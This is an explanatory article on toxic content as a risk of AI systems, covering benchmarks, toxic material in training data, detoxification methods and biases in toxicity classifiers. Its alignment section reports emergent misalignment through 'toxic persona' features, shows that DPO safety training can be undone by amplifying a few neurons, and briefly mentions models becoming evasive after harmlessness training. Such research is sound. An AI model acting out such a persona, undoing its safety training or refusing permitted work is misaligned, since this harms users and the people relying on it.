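# Exposure to toxic content as a risk of AI systems

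## What does the category cover, and why do AI systems produce toxic content?

Toxic content covers hateful, harassing, violent, sexual or otherwise abusive material. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can write slurs or threats, and image generators can produce violent or pornographic pictures. Users sometimes ask for this material, but it can also appear in response to a harmless request.

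The AI Risk Repository is a database that researchers at MIT and partner institutions compile from other people's lists of AI risks. The version published in the journal *Patterns*, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), sorts 1,725 risks from 74 documents into seven domains and 24 subdomains. "Exposure to toxic content" is subdomain 1.2 in the first domain, Discrimination and toxicity, which also covers unfair discrimination (1.1) and systems that work worse for some groups than for others (1.3).

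### The definition and its edges

The core of the definition is "AI that exposes users to harmful, abusive, unsafe or inappropriate content". This includes advice and encouragement, such as a chatbot urging someone towards a dangerous act. The examples include hate speech, extremism and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as well as content that only breaks community norms, such as profanity, pornography and inflammatory political speech.

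Subdomain 1.2 contains 8% of the risks in the database, tied for the largest share of any subdomain, but only 33% of the documents mention it. Unfair discrimination has a smaller share of the risks (6%) but appears in 63% of the documents. The likely explanation is that frameworks that cover toxic content divide it into many separate risks, such as hate, violence and sexual material. These percentages are based only on what the frameworks list. Slattery and colleagues did not rate likelihood or severity, so the 8% does not measure how often people encounter toxic output.

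The harms described range from passing discomfort to serious and possibly lasting psychological, social or physical consequences. The content varies widely too. Profanity is lawful in most settings and many adults don't mind it, while CSAM is illegal and often records a crime against a real child. A single "rate of toxic output" that pools the two would be close to meaningless, so interpreting any statistic about the category requires knowing which part of it the researchers measured.

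The border with deliberate misuse is blurred too. Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a fake nude of a classmate. This harms the classmate, who may never have used the system. The repository puts "creating humiliating or sexual imagery" under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which is subdomain 4.3 in the paper and 4.2 on the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. There is a logic to this, since in 1.2 the system shows content to a user, while in 4.3 someone uses the system against another person. But the same missing safeguard in a generator can allow both, and anyone who comes across the fake picture online has been exposed to toxic content in the ordinary sense. Slattery and colleagues allow a risk to span several domains, and they code separately whether a human or an AI system caused it and whether it was intended.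 They have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new cases the same way.

Incident data provide only limited evidence of how often AI systems expose people to toxic content. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share of reported incidents in the first domain that fall under 1.2 has risen since 2020, while the share for unfair discrimination has fallen. The share for 1.2 could rise without any increase in cases if other incidents in the domain became rarer or less newsworthy. The reports come from the AI Incident Database, where experts and members of the public submit them voluntarily, so the tracker is better evidence of what people notice and report than of what happens. A language model assigns the reports to categories, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative rates its agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two experts. The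 initiative also warns of sampling bias and asks readers to treat the trends as indicative.

### How a language model writes, and how a classifier scores the result

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, they adjust the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, so that the token that really came next becomes slightly more probable. Training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text, where xₜ is the token at position t. This formula treats toxic text the same as any other text. If sentences that begin a certain way tend to end in an insult in the training text, the model reduces the sum by giving the insult a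 high probability.

Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training that starts from the pretrained weights. It uses narrower material, such as example conversations or answers that people preferred. Developers use it partly to make toxic answers rarer.

The program then produces text by sampling. It draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A common refinement, nucleus sampling, restricts each draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.9, which excludes very unlikely tokens. Because the draws are random, one prompt can lead to many different continuations. A single non-toxic continuation is little evidence that the others will be non-toxic too, so researchers have to sample a model many times to learn how it behaves.

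Nobody can read millions of continuations, so the scoring falls to a toxicity classifier, a second model that estimates how likely people are to judge a text toxic. The one that researchers have used most widely on language models is Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit built for online comments. Its notion of toxicity is a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. The output is a number between 0 and 1, and it is a probability, not a degree of severity. A score of 0.9 means that readers would very probably call the text toxic. It does not mean that the text is three times as bad as one with a score of 0.3. A crude playground insult may well outscore a calmly worded argument for driving a minority out of the country, because almost everybody recognises the insult for what it is. (The classifier also misjudges some groups' ways of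 writing, which matters a good deal later on.)

### RealToxicityPrompts

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) combined these pieces in an experiment that shaped most later work. The researchers studied what they called toxic degeneration, in which a language model drifts into toxic text even from a harmless start. They took 100,000 sentences from English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each sentence in half, and used the first half as a prompt. About 77,000 of the prompts scored below 0.5 on Perspective API and were counted as non-toxic. Five models then continued each prompt 25 times, with up to 20 tokens per continuation.

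Their main measure, the toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

| Model | Text it learned from, or mode of use | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Books | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | Web pages linked on Reddit | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | Web pages, books, Wikipedia | 0.50 | 0.87 |
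| CTRL | Set to write like web text | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL-WIKI | Set to write like Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.82 |

Each model produced something toxic at least once for roughly half of the harmless prompts. Size made little difference. GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many weights as the version of GPT-2 tested and did no better.

A toxicity probability of 0.5 over 25 continuations implies a much lower risk for someone who sees only one. If each continuation independently has the same chance p of being toxic, the toxicity probability, which is the chance that at least one of the 25 is toxic, is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵. Setting this to 0.5 gives p = 1 − 0.5^(1/25) ≈ 0.027, or roughly one continuation in 37. The table's range for non-toxic prompts, 0.44 to 0.60, corresponds to about 2.3% to 3.6% per continuation.

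Independence is a fair assumption here, since each continuation of a given prompt is a fresh draw, but some prompts are much riskier than others. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led all five models to produce at least one continuation with a score of 0.9 or more. The innocuous ones among them often ended in an opening quotation mark or in the first words of a stock phrase, such as "full of". A very risky prompt counts only once, however many of its 25 continuations are toxic, so when risk varies like this, the average rate per sample has to be higher than 2.7% to produce the same 0.5. The 2.7% is therefore best read as a lower bound for this set of prompts.

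But these prompts are not typical of everyday text. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so Gehman and colleagues oversampled them so that half of the 100,000 sentences scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. The prompts are the first halves of all 100,000 sentences, and only about 22,000 of them scored that high on their own. At least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts therefore come from sentences where the human writer went on to write something toxic. A model that predicts web text well should continue some of those prompts with toxic text.

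Models can produce toxic text even without a prompt. When Gehman and colleagues generated unprompted text from five models, the most toxic of 100 outputs had an expected toxicity score above 0.5 for every model. The scores come from a classifier, Perspective API, and are somewhat noisy. The researchers judged 100 of GPT-2's texts by hand and agreed with the classifier on 80% of them, compared with 88% for web documents written by people.

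These figures are old, as all five models date from 2020 or earlier. Gehman and colleagues tested the models after pretraining, without the later training that turns a text predictor into a polite assistant. The figures still show how readily models can produce toxic text before developers work to reduce it.

### Toxic text in the training data

Models trained to predict web pages probably produce abuse because some of those pages contain it. Gehman and colleagues ran Perspective API over GPT-2's training data, about 8 million documents, and 4.3% of them scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. That was higher than the 2.1% in an open replica of similar size, even though GPT-2's makers had used a blocklist to keep out offensive Reddit communities. GPT-2's training data also included at least 40,000 documents that users had shared on a pro-Trump forum that Reddit later quarantined, and 4,000 from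 a white-nationalist forum that it banned.

A toxic share of a few per cent is in line with estimates for the internet at large, as Gehman and colleagues point out, so the people who compiled the data need not have been especially careless. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages used in many training sets, looks similar. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) cites an estimate by Luccioni and Viviano that 4% to 5% of the archive contains hate speech.

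Other results from the 2020 experiment also suggest that the data caused the behaviour, which the presence of toxic text alone does not prove. GPT-1 was the most toxic of the five models, and the books it was trained on contained a correspondingly high level of toxic text. CTRL in its Wikipedia mode was clearly the least toxic when it wrote without a prompt. The most direct evidence came from further pretraining GPT-2. Training on toxic web documents raised its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.77, and training on clean ones lowered it. However, CTRL's Wikipedia mode lost most of its advantage when given a prompt, so toxicity also depends heavily on the text a model is asked to continue.

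### LAION and the image generators

Image generators learn from captioned pictures. The best-documented collections come from LAION, a non-profit organisation whose datasets helped to train Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator. These datasets are well documented because they are open. OpenAI and Google kept the training data for their early image models private, so outsiders could not check whether it contained less toxic content.

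LAION (2023) stresses that the datasets contain web links and captions but no images. Whoever trains a model downloads the pictures. The first release, LAION-400M, held about 414 million pairs from Common Crawl. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe audited it within weeks of its release in 2021. They typed everyday words into the dataset's search page, including "big", "Asian" and words for mother and aunt, and got back pornography, including images of rape. Because the search tool could have been at fault, they also counted how often certain words appeared in the same entry as sexual terms. Of the 34,516 entries with the word "Desi", a term for people and things of South Asian origin, 34% also contained a word from a short list of sexual terms. The share was 28% for "Latina" and 16% for "Nun".

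The researchers knew their word list was crude. It included "hot", which a plain string match can also find in "photo". LAION's automatic filter had marked 79% of the suspect "Desi" entries as unlikely to be unsafe. Either the filter missed many unsafe entries or the word list caught many harmless ones, and probably both. Still, the search results clearly show that a large amount of explicit material had got into the dataset.

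Two years later, in *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate-speech classifier over samples of 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from its successor LAION-2B-en, which has about 2 billion English pairs. The share of captions that scored above 0.5 for hateful, targeted or aggressive speech was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger. Birhane and colleagues report a rise of about 12%, a cautious figure because it compares the top of the smaller dataset's confidence interval with the bottom of the larger's. The central estimates differ by about 15%. The absolute increase is only about 0.05 percentage points, but a rate of 0.344% across the whole larger dataset amounts to about 8 million captions.

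Birhane and colleagues read this as evidence that scale makes datasets more hateful. They may be right, but LAION had also loosened its quality filter between the two releases, which they mention as another possible cause, and two datasets are too few to separate the explanations. Their finding that image-based filters miss hateful text seems better supported. LAION's safety score was based only on the image, and after every image above the recommended threshold was removed, 0.24% of the remaining captions still scored as probably hateful. Some of these captions were about sexual violence against women, even though the images were inoffensive.

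In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported on a search for child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, an even larger collection of more than 5 billion links. The search relied mainly on hash matching. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from an image file, and child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so a researcher can find matches without looking at the pictures. Thiel also used classifiers and searched for images that resembled the known ones. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the team did not view the material and passed the matches to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*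 reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties validated 1,008.

Before Thiel's count, anti-abuse researchers had believed that image generators produced abuse images of children only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children (Fortune, 2023). The count established that the training data also contained real abuse images, which matters to the children in them however few there are. It did not establish how much these images contributed to the models' output. The validated links made up about 0.00002% of the dataset, and a model could perhaps do the same harm without them by combining the other two kinds of material.

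LAION took its datasets down as soon as the findings became public. Eight months later, LAION (2024) released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing the old dataset with more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations and further hashes from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Stanford. LAION calls this an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then, but the bound applies only to material those organisations already knew about, since hash lists cannot identify an image that nobody has reported. The stricter of the new dataset's two versions also leaves out most other sexual content, about 176 million pairs. LAION conceded that the best available filters "alone are not reliable enough" to keep CSAM out of data collected at this scale, and it urged other developers to use hash lists too.

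Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the new release and called for distributors to withdraw the "tainted models" next. One of these was an old, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion that the Stanford team had named as the most popular model for explicit imagery. It remained easy to obtain until Runway ML, a New York company, removed it in late August 2024.

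A more recent audit, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), used automatic tools to find people throughout LAION-400M and label the perceived gender and ethnicity of nearly 200 million of them. Men, and people whom the tools labelled as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared alongside crime-related or negative content more often than expected by chance. The ethnicity labels are unreliable, since two human annotators agreed only moderately and the classifier did about as well. The audit measured bias and did not count toxic items, but it quantified the link between data and model behaviour, which earlier audits had mostly assumed. How often images of men and women appeared with particular caption words predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in two kinds of model trained on LAION data, Stable Diffusion and the image-matching model CLIP. These audits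 contain no comparable figure for hate or pornography.

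## How is toxic output reduced, and is that alignment?

Developers can reduce toxic output, which is called detoxification, by changing how a trained model picks its words or what it learns in training. Researchers disagree about how deeply detoxification changes a model, and therefore about whether it counts as alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values and intentions.

### Decoding-time methods

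A decoding-time method changes the probabilities from which the program draws the next token, without changing the model's weights. The crudest version sets the probabilities of a list of banned words to zero, but many insults contain no swearword. When Gehman and colleagues did this to GPT-2, the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts (the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25) fell only from 0.48 to 0.43.

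Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replaced the list with two helper models, both versions of GPT-2. They trained one, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the human annotators had marked as toxic. They trained the other, the expert, on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked. At each step, the base model and both helpers give every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The method combines the scores:

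new logits = base + a × (expert − anti-expert)

Liu and colleagues set the strength, *a*, to 2. The program turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose the only candidates are an insult and a neutral word, and the base model gives both a logit of 2, so each has a probability of 50%. The expert gives the insult a logit of 0 and the neutral word 1, and the anti-expert gives the insult 1 and the neutral word 0. The insult's new logit is 2 + 2 × (0 − 1) = 0, and the neutral word's is 2 + 2 × (1 − 0) = 4. The insult's probability falls to e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁴), or about 2%.

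A word's logit changes only if the expert and anti-expert rate the word differently, which probably explains why the expert is weak by itself. Text written by the expert alone had a toxicity probability of 0.464, against 0.520 for the untreated GPT-2 Large and 0.128 for the full combination. The expert and anti-expert can also be much smaller than the model they steer, and about 650 toxic comments were enough to train a useful anti-expert. Human raters saw a more modest effect. When they compared single continuations, they judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, presumably because most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless anyway.

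Three other methods differ mainly in where they get the signal that steers the model away from toxic text. PPLM uses a classifier to nudge the model's internal activations in a less toxic direction at each token. GeDi runs one small model with a toxic and a non-toxic label, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate how each candidate token changes the odds that the text is toxic. Self-debiasing describes the unwanted behaviour in a prompt and lowers the probability of tokens that the description makes more likely, so it needs no second model.

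### Changing the training data

Models learn abuse from their training text, so the obvious remedy is to filter it out before pretraining. But classifiers also discard some harmless text by mistake, and filtering can weaken the model. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Longpre and colleagues in which filtering made models worse at recognising toxicity and at most question-answering tasks.

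Further pretraining a finished model on clean text takes less compute than training a new one. When Gehman and colleagues did this to GPT-2 with about 150,000 documents, the model's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell to 0.23. They also tried keeping the toxic documents, putting a "toxic" or "non-toxic" tag in front of every document, and then prompting the model with the non-toxic tag, but this barely helped. Tagging worked much better when Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used it from the start of pretraining. Their tags came from a scoring model that stood in for human preferences, and the best version reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten.

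The table gives toxicity probabilities on non-toxic prompts from two comparisons. Gehman and colleagues ran the 2020 comparison, and Liu and colleagues ran the 2021 one on a larger GPT-2.

| Method | Kind | 2020 test | 2021 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | – | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Tagged documents | Training | 0.44 | – |
| Banned-word list | Decoding | 0.43 | – |
| Further pretraining on clean text | Training | 0.23 | 0.36 |
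| PPLM | Decoding | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| GeDi | Decoding | – | 0.22 |
| DExperts | Decoding | – | 0.13 |

The 0.17 makes PPLM look better than it was because it is based on 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. Gehman and colleagues generated fewer because PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. If 17% of prompts lead to toxic text within 10 continuations, up to 1 − 0.83^2.5 ≈ 37% would do so within 25. The comparable figure is therefore between 0.17 and 0.37, and clean-text pretraining may well have been the better method. Liu and colleagues, who had to retrain PPLM's classifier for their larger model, found that PPLM had almost no effect.

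Rankings of detoxification methods also depend on how the program samples. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) compared several methods at a low temperature, which makes the program almost always choose the most probable token. It measured the share of 1,199 especially provocative prompts that led to at least one toxic text in three attempts. DExperts reduced this share only from 0.639 to 0.562, while GeDi reduced it to 0.250.

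The paper's own method, TIDE, reduced measured toxicity to 0.003. TIDE makes small random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, checks which changes lead to less toxic continuations, and adjusts the numbers in that direction, without changing the prompt's wording. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 4.13 to 5.53, so the output became somewhat less natural. The 0.003 is less impressive than it looks because TIDE keeps adjusting until Perspective API scores the text below 0.5, and the test counts texts that the same API scores above 0.5. TIDE still did well when a different classifier graded the text, which is better evidence. It is also slow and can take up to nine seconds to generate 20 tokens.

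Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) focused on the training data in *Detoxification for LLM*, using a language model to rewrite hateful text while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Further training on the rewritten text cut GPT2-XL's toxicity probability from 0.54 to 0.18, but it also made the output more repetitive, halving a measure of distinct word pairs. The researchers present this as removing toxicity at the source, but they trained existing models further, so their experiment does not show what would happen if a model never saw the toxic originals.

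### RLHF and Constitutional AI

Chatbot developers mostly rely on preference training, which covers far more than toxicity. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became the standard method after Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

1. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and developers fine-tune the model on them.
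2. The model produces several answers to each prompt and people rank them. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected one y₋, training minimises −log σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋)), where r is the predicted reward and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers earn more reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

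InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. The advantage disappeared without that request, and InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic text. It had become better at following instructions, both to be respectful and to be toxic.

Developers later trained models more directly against harmful answers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers try to elicit harmful answers from the model and pick the more harmful of two answers. The harmlessness data conflicted with the goal of helpfulness, and models trained on it tended to become evasive.

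Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced later in 2022, replaces human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgements. The model answers a provocative request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and revises it. Developers fine-tune the model on these revisions. The fine-tuned model then produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. Developers use these choices to train the reward model for reinforcement learning. They still use human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than earlier models trained with RLHF, and it was also less evasive.

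How well these methods work depends heavily on the prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave a toxic output rate of 0.73% for GPT-4 on RealToxicityPrompts, down from 6.48% for GPT-3.5. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) tested four smaller open models that had also been through alignment training, and between 34% and 40% of the outputs were toxic. Their prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them hateful without any swearing.

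These models can recognise toxicity very well. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separated toxic from non-toxic ToxiGen sentences almost perfectly, but still produced toxic text for 39.5% of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues had each model use this ability to flag and rewrite its own toxic sentences, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. The share of prompts that led to toxic text fell to between 8% and 22%. The training and test prompts both came from ToxiGen, so the reduction may be smaller on other material.

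### The dispute over alignment

Some researchers treat toxicity as an early, measurable case of alignment. Preference training moves a pretrained model from imitating web text towards behaving as people want. Toxicity is easy to score, so it is convenient for studying methods that developers also use for goals that are harder to measure.

A sceptic would reply that detoxification only suppresses outputs. A company has commercial reasons to keep slurs out of its product, and a model could stop producing slurs without any change in what it pursues elsewhere. On this view, a low toxicity score shows that the company has protected its brand, but is weak evidence about whether a more capable model would, for example, deceive its users.

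The best-known evidence for the sceptic comes from inside GPT-2. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained the medium-sized version with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a shortcut that skips the reward model. Given a prompt with a preferred and a rejected continuation, DPO minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))])

Here π is the probability the model in training gives a continuation, π₀ is the original model's probability, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one. Lee and colleagues prepared about 24,600 pairs, using PPLM in reverse to write the toxic continuation in each. On prompts chosen to provoke extreme output, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

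Lee and colleagues then looked at what had changed. Each layer of GPT-2 contains thousands of neurons, and each active neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's representation of the text. Some of these vectors make swearwords and insults more likely. DPO left these toxic vectors practically unchanged, but small shifts across the earlier layers had moved the representation so that it activated them less. They undid this by making seven of the toxic neurons ten times easier to activate, which brought the score back up to 0.458.

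Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found the account incomplete. Reduced activation of toxic neurons explained only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from tiny shifts across all the neurons, slightly more than half of which now pushed away from toxicity while the others pushed towards it. The weights had still barely moved, so this finding doesn't support the idea that DPO changes the model deeply.

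Alignment concerns what a system tends to do, and a model that can produce slurs may still have a firm tendency not to, just as a content moderator needs to know slurs but doesn't have to use them. The ability alone therefore doesn't show that the model is still toxic. But the evidence does show that the tendency is fragile, at least against someone who can edit the weights, and anyone can edit the weights of an open model.

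Some newer methods try to remove the model's ability to produce toxic text. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier to tell from the model's internal state whether a token belongs to a toxic continuation. At the same time, they train the language model to make this impossible, while keeping its predictions on harmless text close to the original. The average toxicity score of GPT-2 Small fell to 0.096, compared with 0.151 with DPO. Toxicity was also harder to restore with a little fine-tuning. The largest model tested had only about 2 billion weights. A model that cannot tell toxic text from harmless text internally may also be a poor judge of abuse.

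The results of Li and colleagues point the other way. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. More 4chan made the untreated model more toxic, as one would expect. After DPO the order reversed. These are average scores on RealToxicityPrompts, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Share of 4chan text | DPO model |
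|---|---|
| 0% | 29.67 |
| 5% | 19.85 |
| 10% | 13.02 |
| 15% | 13.19 |
| 20% | 15.97 |

Before treatment, the clean model scored 31.15 and the 10% model 46.08. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic examples represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. In support, they found that simple classifiers detected toxicity from a model's internal activity more accurately when the model had been trained on 4chan text. The benefit was much smaller with ordinary fine-tuning, where 10% 4chan text lowered the score only from 28.00 to 25.78. It is also unclear whether the best share for a large model would be close to 10%. Still, the experiment weakens the assumption that a model can avoid abuse only if it hasn't learned what abuse is, and so weakens the sceptic's argument that alignment has failed if a model still represents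 toxicity.

None of this shows whether toxicity is related to a model's behaviour in other areas. The most relevant evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated topics. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment (2025)* traced this to features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. A "toxic persona" feature was particularly effective at controlling the misalignment. Amplifying it made a model misbehave more broadly, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour. The feature's activity sometimes revealed that training was going wrong before tests of the model's answers did.

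Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Amplifying a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting single features in misaligned models brought the rate back to nearly normal. They searched a million web documents for the features' likely origin and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

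The persona results are the strongest reason to think that toxicity is more than rudeness. A model seems to learn an abusive character's traits together, and training that strengthens the character can bring out other harmful behaviour. But a toxic persona doesn't always produce a high score on Perspective API, since a villain can be polite, and a banned-word list lowers the score without changing the persona. The results therefore support treating some toxic output as a warning sign of misalignment, but they don't show that lowering a toxicity score makes a model safer in other respects. A direct test would be to detoxify a model by several methods, fine-tune each version on insecure code, and see whether any of them is less prone to the wider misalignment.

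## What do toxicity scores measure, and who bears the cost of filtering?

Most published evidence that detoxification works consists of lower scores from Jigsaw's Perspective API. The strength of this evidence depends on how good Jigsaw's definition of toxicity is and how fairly the classifier applies it to different people's speech.

### What the score leaves out

Jigsaw defined toxicity as rudeness that drives people out of a discussion, a definition that suits a newspaper's comment section better than a chatbot. A chatbot that gently encourages someone to stop eating is neither rude nor likely to end the conversation, so its messages may well score close to zero.

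Abuse does not always end a discussion, even among people. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the Perspective classifier. They cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were removed from their feeds, so abuse apparently holds some readers' attention. They also found that the training labels do not match Perspective's definition of toxicity, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. The instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic for either reason.

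Perspective scores each text without its context. An insult between friends gets the same score as the same words from a stranger. The classifier tends to flag people answering abuse and to miss hate that takes background knowledge to recognise.

Reading the score as a probability is also a problem, because the chance that a text is toxic depends on how common toxic text is. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic. Suppose that a score of 0.9 is right for such a dataset, so that the odds are 9 to 1 that the text is toxic. If only 5% of the texts are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, and the odds for a text that scores 0.9 fall to 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%. If 1% are toxic, the probability is about 8%. So as a model produces toxic text less often, a larger share of its high-scoring outputs will be false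 alarms, even if the classifier has no bias.

### Why raters disagree

Classifiers learn from human labels, and people often disagree about what is toxic. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had at least three people rate each of several hundred texts from DeepMind's language models. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.49 for the untreated model's texts, so the raters disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance. Earlier studies found similar agreement.

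Some disagreement among raters is noise, but some of it follows from what they believe. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. More conservative raters gave higher toxicity ratings to harmless posts in African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Fifteen posts is a small sample, but a second study with 571 posts also found a link between racist beliefs and milder ratings of anti-Black posts, though a weaker one.

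Developers usually average the ratings into a single label, which hides these differences and favours whichever views are most common among the raters. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores agreed more with the ratings of people who scored high on the racism scale than with those of people who scored low. Jigsaw hasn't documented who its annotators were, so outsiders can't tell whether who they were explains this pattern.

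### A scorer that changed without notice and is about to close

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same prompts in February 2023 that Gehman and colleagues had scored in 2020. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

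They then rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was only about six months old. Results changed for 13 models, which moved 24 models to a different rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place because the share of its outputs that counted as toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models' scores were so close that the ranking probably meant little. But many researchers copy baseline figures from older papers, and if the scorer has since started giving lower scores, a new method looks better than it is.

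Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026, and nobody will be able to rescore text with it after that. Jigsaw says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and it offers no direct help with moving to another. Methods that call Perspective while generating text, such as TIDE, will need a different classifier from January 2027.

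Researchers have several replacements for Perspective, but Hartmann and colleagues find fault with all of them. Detoxify, the most popular open one, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its documentation warns that it marks profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name, which would repeat a problem researchers had with Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, open models from Meta and Google, apply whatever written policy the user supplies, so two papers may use the same model and measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts as a baseline for comparison.

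### Identity words and dialect

Jigsaw's own researchers documented one of the classifier's best-known faults in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). The paper reports that early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, about 58% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). A classifier that treated the word itself as a sign of toxicity would have been right more often than not on that data, but it would have misclassified most gay people's descriptions of themselves.

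Classifiers have a similar problem with African American English (AAE). Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that features of the dialect correlated with toxic labels in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on this data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias with all five.

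### How the bias passes into language models

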